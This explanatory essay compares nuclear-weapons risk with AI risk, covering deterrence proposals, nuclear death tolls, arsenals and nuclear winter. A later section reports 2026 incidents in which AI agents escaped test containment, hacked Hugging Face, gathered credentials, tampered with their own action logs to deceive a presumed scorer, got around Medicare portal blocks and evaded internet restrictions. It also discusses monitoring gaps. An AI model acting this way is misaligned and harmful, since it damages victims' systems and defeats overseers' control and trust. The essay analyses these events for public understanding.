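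The proposal has an advantage over a treaty because it does not require rivals to trust each other. But mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation for a nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake once warheads have landed. MAIM requires a state to strike before the danger appears, based on intelligence estimates of a rival's software. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected in March 2025 that such a policy could encourage preventive attacks and lead to the war it was meant to avoid.

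An invented example shows how often a state might strike by mistake. Suppose that a rival's project is close to superintelligence in 1 year out of 20, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 90 per cent of those years but also in 10 per cent of the others. In 200 years they would give 9 correct warnings and 19 false ones. If the state bombed a data centre after every alarm, about two in three of its attacks would be on projects that were no immediate threat, and the rival might have nuclear weapons.

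Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that states would start with secret sabotage, which does less damage and is easier to deny. But secret sabotage is a poor deterrent if the victim takes it for an ordinary fault, and engineers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. More violent attacks would make the threat more convincing but also make war more likely. Inspections would reduce false alarms, but states that let foreign inspectors into their most valuable laboratories would already have much of the trust that the proposal was meant not to require.

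## What has actually gone wrong so far with each?

Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted states to act on a forecast, before a superintelligence could do any harm. Deaths are firmer evidence than forecasts or near misses, and nuclear weapons have so far killed far more people than machines that escaped their makers' control.

### Deaths from bombs, tests and machines

The United States dropped one nuclear weapon on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki in August 1945, and no country has used one in war since. American investigators in the 1940s estimated that about 110,000 people had died by the end of 1945, while a later study led by Japanese scientists put the figure at about 210,000. The estimates differ so much partly because nobody knew how many people were in the two cities when they were attacked.

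Nuclear tests have killed people too, but most of the victims are impossible to identify. Governments have set off more than 2,000 test explosions, about a quarter of them in the atmosphere. Fallout can cause cancer many years later, and a doctor cannot tell such a cancer from any other. Researchers therefore estimate the dose people received and multiply it by the risk per unit of dose. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War calculated in 1991 that atmospheric tests would cause 430,000 fatal cancers by 2000 and about 2.4 million in the end. In 1997 the US National Cancer Institute estimated that radioactive iodine from the tests in Nevada would give between 11,000 and 212,000 Americans thyroid cancer, which is usually curable. These calculations assume that even a tiny dose carries a proportionate risk, which nobody has been able to confirm directly.

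Automatic machines have also killed people. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three airmen. In 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down, and 346 people died in the crashes. These accidents support Wiener's fear of fast machines that act on bad information. Neither system learned or chose its own aims, so the accidents provide little evidence about machines escaping human control.

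### Arsenals and treaties in 2026

The number of warheads peaked at more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s, according to L'Orient Today (2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 in January 2026. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired and waiting to be dismantled. SIPRI counts 4,012 as deployed with missiles and aircraft, while Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in their estimates for the Federation of American Scientists, count 3,912. Governments keep the exact numbers secret, so a difference of a hundred is not surprising. Both groups estimate that at least 2,100 warheads are on high alert.

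The world's total number of nuclear warheads fell by 144 during 2025, but the number that armed forces could use rose by 141, L'Orient Today reports. It was the ninth annual rise in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). SIPRI explains that the total is falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads, and expects new warheads to outnumber the dismantled ones soon.

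The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and let each inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. According to Defence Industry Europe, SIPRI considers the expiry one of several reasons arms control is weakening. Russia could now add warheads mainly by fitting more to each modernised missile, while the United States could load more onto existing launchers and bring empty ones back into service (The Washington Times, 2026). China, which New START never covered, has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country.

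The older treaties against atmospheric tests and the spread of nuclear weapons remain in force, but SIPRI warns of growing uncertainty about how far states are building AI into nuclear command and control. Inspectors cannot count the decisions that officers leave to software the way they can count missile silos.

### How a nuclear war could starve distant countries

The largest forecasts of deaths in a nuclear war come from nuclear winter, not from the explosions. Bombs would set cities on fire, and the fires would produce soot. If a fire is large and hot enough, rising air carries the soot high into the atmosphere, where sunlight warms it and it rises further. Rain can't wash it out at that height, so it spreads around the world and stays for years. The soot reduces the sunlight reaching the ground, so temperatures and rainfall drop, the growing season shortens, and harvests fail even in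 countries that were not bombed.

Lili Xia and colleagues followed these steps in the journal Nature Food in 2022, using models of the climate, crops and fisheries. They assumed that international trade in food would stop, and that each country would give some of its people just enough to survive and the others nothing. Three of their six scenarios show the range:

| War | Warheads | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
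|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These figures describe what would happen if such wars took place and produced that much soot. The last scenario uses more warheads than all nine states now have deployed, though the United States and Russia could draw on their reserves. India and Pakistan have enough warheads for the second scenario, but most of them probably yield much less than 100 kilotons. Xia and colleagues also left out some ways survivors might adapt, such as producing food from unusual sources.

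The main dispute is over the amount of soot that would reach the upper atmosphere. A simple calculation multiplies four quantities:

soot aloft = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of fuel that becomes soot × share of soot that rises high enough

Suppose 100 bombs each burn 13 square kilometres, and 2 per cent of the fuel becomes soot. With 100 kilograms of fuel per square metre and 80 per cent of the soot rising high enough to stay aloft, about 2 million tonnes remains there and could cause years of cooling. With 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre and 5 per cent of the soot rising that high, only 13,000 tonnes remains, 160 times less, and it could cause almost no cooling.

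Researchers have disagreed over how much would burn in a nuclear war and how high the soot would rise. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated a 100-bomb war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it. Alan Robock, who also worked on the famine study, and two colleagues replied that the Los Alamos group had chosen an area with too little to burn and had stopped the fire simulation too early. In 2020 a group at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, found that the result depended heavily on the amount of fuel.

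Real fires partly support each side of the debate over nuclear winter. In 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who had helped to develop the nuclear winter theory, had warned that such smoke might damage harvests in Asia, but it stayed low and soon fell out of the air. In 2017 smoke from forest fires in British Columbia rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres over two months because the sun heated it, and satellites could track it for some eight months. The Canadian fires confirm that sunlight can make soot rise, but they do not show how much soot a burning city would send up.

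Congress asked the US National Academies to review the evidence. Their 2025 report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, examined each stage from the choice of targets to the effects on society and found important gaps at every one, including how much fuel modern cities contain and how their fires would behave. It recommended that research groups compare their models on the same scenarios, and did not endorse any one estimate of deaths. Nuclear winter is therefore plausible and its mechanism is known, but its size is very uncertain. Even without it, the third scenario would directly kill more people than any war in history.

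### AI agents in real systems

In 2026 several AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks, broke into computers without authorisation. The most serious known case happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Agents that should have worked alone began to exchange messages, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model running with fewer safeguards than the company's products.

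OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on an improvised message board. The agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

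Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents had attacked it. It reported that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, but was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' data. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had taken some private data and had also gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. It reported no effect on its own customers' data. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated the research model.

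Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack. Many of the agents shut down at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not discover, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July. By comparison, NORAD took about eight minutes in 1979 to establish that the missiles on its screens were not real.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then used a model it could run on its own computers.

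An earlier case in Australia came to light two months later. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on health care when the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance programme, blocked its access to some information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" and found a way around the blocks. The agent read public and non-public files. It also wrote files to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*.

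Both OpenAI and the Australian government said they had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the agents' visits to three other official websites appeared entirely normal. Albanese was angrier about the delay. OpenAI said it had discovered the breach in August, but told the government only on 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) adds that investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach. The government also delayed, according to emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

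Anthropic was involved as well as OpenAI. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported that month.

None of the published accounts reports a death or lasting damage to a public service. It is also unclear whether any of these cases was a near miss. Failed checks on a false missile warning could have led to nuclear war, whereas the agents would probably have stolen more data in search of a better test result if Hugging Face had not locked them out. OpenAI reasonably called the incident a "warning shot", but it was a narrow escape from catastrophe only if we assume that more capable agents would behave the same way inside more important systems.

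### Was the fault in the goal, the training or the set-up?

OpenAI gave its agents a clear goal. It told each agent to use one particular weakness in the target and warned that any other method would fail. But Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets could not be broken that way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack came from those 198.

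The agents soon worked out the hidden data by another route. They kept going because they had read the published description of the test and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had found the data. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. Some also tampered with the records of their own actions to deceive it. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have passed days earlier by handing in what they already had.

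This is close to Wiener's warning about giving a machine an imitation of one's purpose, because OpenAI wanted to measure skill and the agents pursued a passing mark. It is also evidence against Pinker's view that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to do what people meant. These models write out their reasoning before they act, and one agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90 per cent joined in. Others refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

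OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that the training had rewarded complicated kinds of cheating, and that these had become more common as the run went on. OpenAI also suspected that the agents had learned to seek one another out because it had trained models to work in teams. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the training, so this part of the explanation relies on OpenAI's own account.

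OpenAI's set-up then let the agents act on these habits. It started tens of thousands of agents at once and let many of them run for days. Elsewhere it used software to monitor models' reasoning, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In later trials, the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT made attacks of this kind over 100 times less likely. One team had noticed the message board and the internet access in late May, but the people who handled an outage in July did not understand the significance of either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs.

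Samuel would rightly have blamed each of these failures on people, who rewarded the cheating, set the impossible tasks and left the monitors off. But he also expected people's control to grow with their understanding, and OpenAI understood how to produce these agents without foreseeing what they would do. The incident supports Wiener on foresight and speed, the two subjects of his 1960 article. The Medicare case does too, on a smaller scale, because a harmless request for statistics led to a break-in nobody had asked for.

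The evidence for machines with aims of their own is weaker. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents did collect passwords and access because these might be useful later, as Omohundro had predicted machines with almost any goal would do. But others risked failing their own tests to get information for the group, which a machine pursuing only its own score would not do.

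Conclusions about the agents' motives also need some caution. The investigators had far more text than three people could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Pauses and objections

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. This method trains a model by rewarding successful actions. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks.

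Despite the new controls, another OpenAI agent in training got past restrictions on internet access on 20 September and put questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. This suggests that the company had become quicker to notice and react but still could not contain every agent. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) had reported at the start of the month that laboratories could no longer guarantee containment, and that researchers did not expect better security alone to solve the problem.

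In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace and proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to only the first step. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei and promised to do the same. On 25 September, the American government announced its dialogue with China and a channel between the two countries for AI incidents. The United States and the Soviet Union had set up their hotline for a similar reason in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Such a channel helps only if the government using it already knows about the incident, and the Australian government did not know for almost three months.

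Others saw no need to slow down. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied on 15 September that the whole industry did not have to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. Later that month, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

There is a reasonable case against a general slowdown. The harm so far has been small, and the companies have identified faults that they can correct without stopping all progress. If each company holds back a model when it finds a problem, a general slowdown could delay useful work for little gain. But a company can hold back only for problems it has found, and OpenAI's agents had been getting onto the internet without permission for about six weeks before they reached Hugging Face. The pauses were also voluntary, and each company decided for itself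 when to resume, whereas New START, while it worked, let each side check the other.

### What 81 quiet years are worth

By August 2026, 81 years had passed without another nuclear attack in war. If the chance of an attack is *p* in every year, and the years are independent, the chance of 81 years without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>81</sup>. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, for example, this is 0.99<sup>81</sup>, or about 0.44.

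| Risk each year | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of at least one attack in the next 81 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 33% |
| 1% | 44% | 56% |
| 2% | 19% | 81% |
| 3% | 8% | 92% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

The 81 years since the last nuclear attack make a risk of 5 per cent a year hard to believe. They do not rule out 1 per cent, and at that rate another attack within the next 81 years is more likely than not. Someone who began by thinking annual risks of 0.1 and 2 per cent equally likely should now give the lower figure a probability of about 83 per cent. The record is therefore some evidence of safety, but it does not settle whether another attack is unlikely or probable.

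The risk has also changed from year to year. It was surely higher during the Cuban missile crisis than in most years since, so an average over the whole period may be a poor guide to a future without New START. The record also can't include a war that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. The false alarms of the Cold War provide some information about how attacks might begin, but not a reliable estimate of how often they will.

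The same calculation is even less informative for AI. Agents able to break into well-defended companies are very new. If they have existed for two years, a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe each year would still have left a 49 per cent chance of no catastrophe. Calendar years are also a poor unit, because companies may run a few thousand agents in one year and many millions in the next. Outsiders don't know how many runs there have been or how many went wrong. In 1980 the Senate could count NORAD's emergency conferences, but The Decoder reports that METR is still asking for the access it would need to learn how often similar incidents happen during training.

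We have no reason to expect the risk to stay constant as machines become more capable. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 per cent in the first year and doubles every year after that. The chance of getting through the first five years without one is 97 per cent, but the chance of a catastrophe in the next five is 71 per cent. The record after five years would probably look the same as if there had been no risk.
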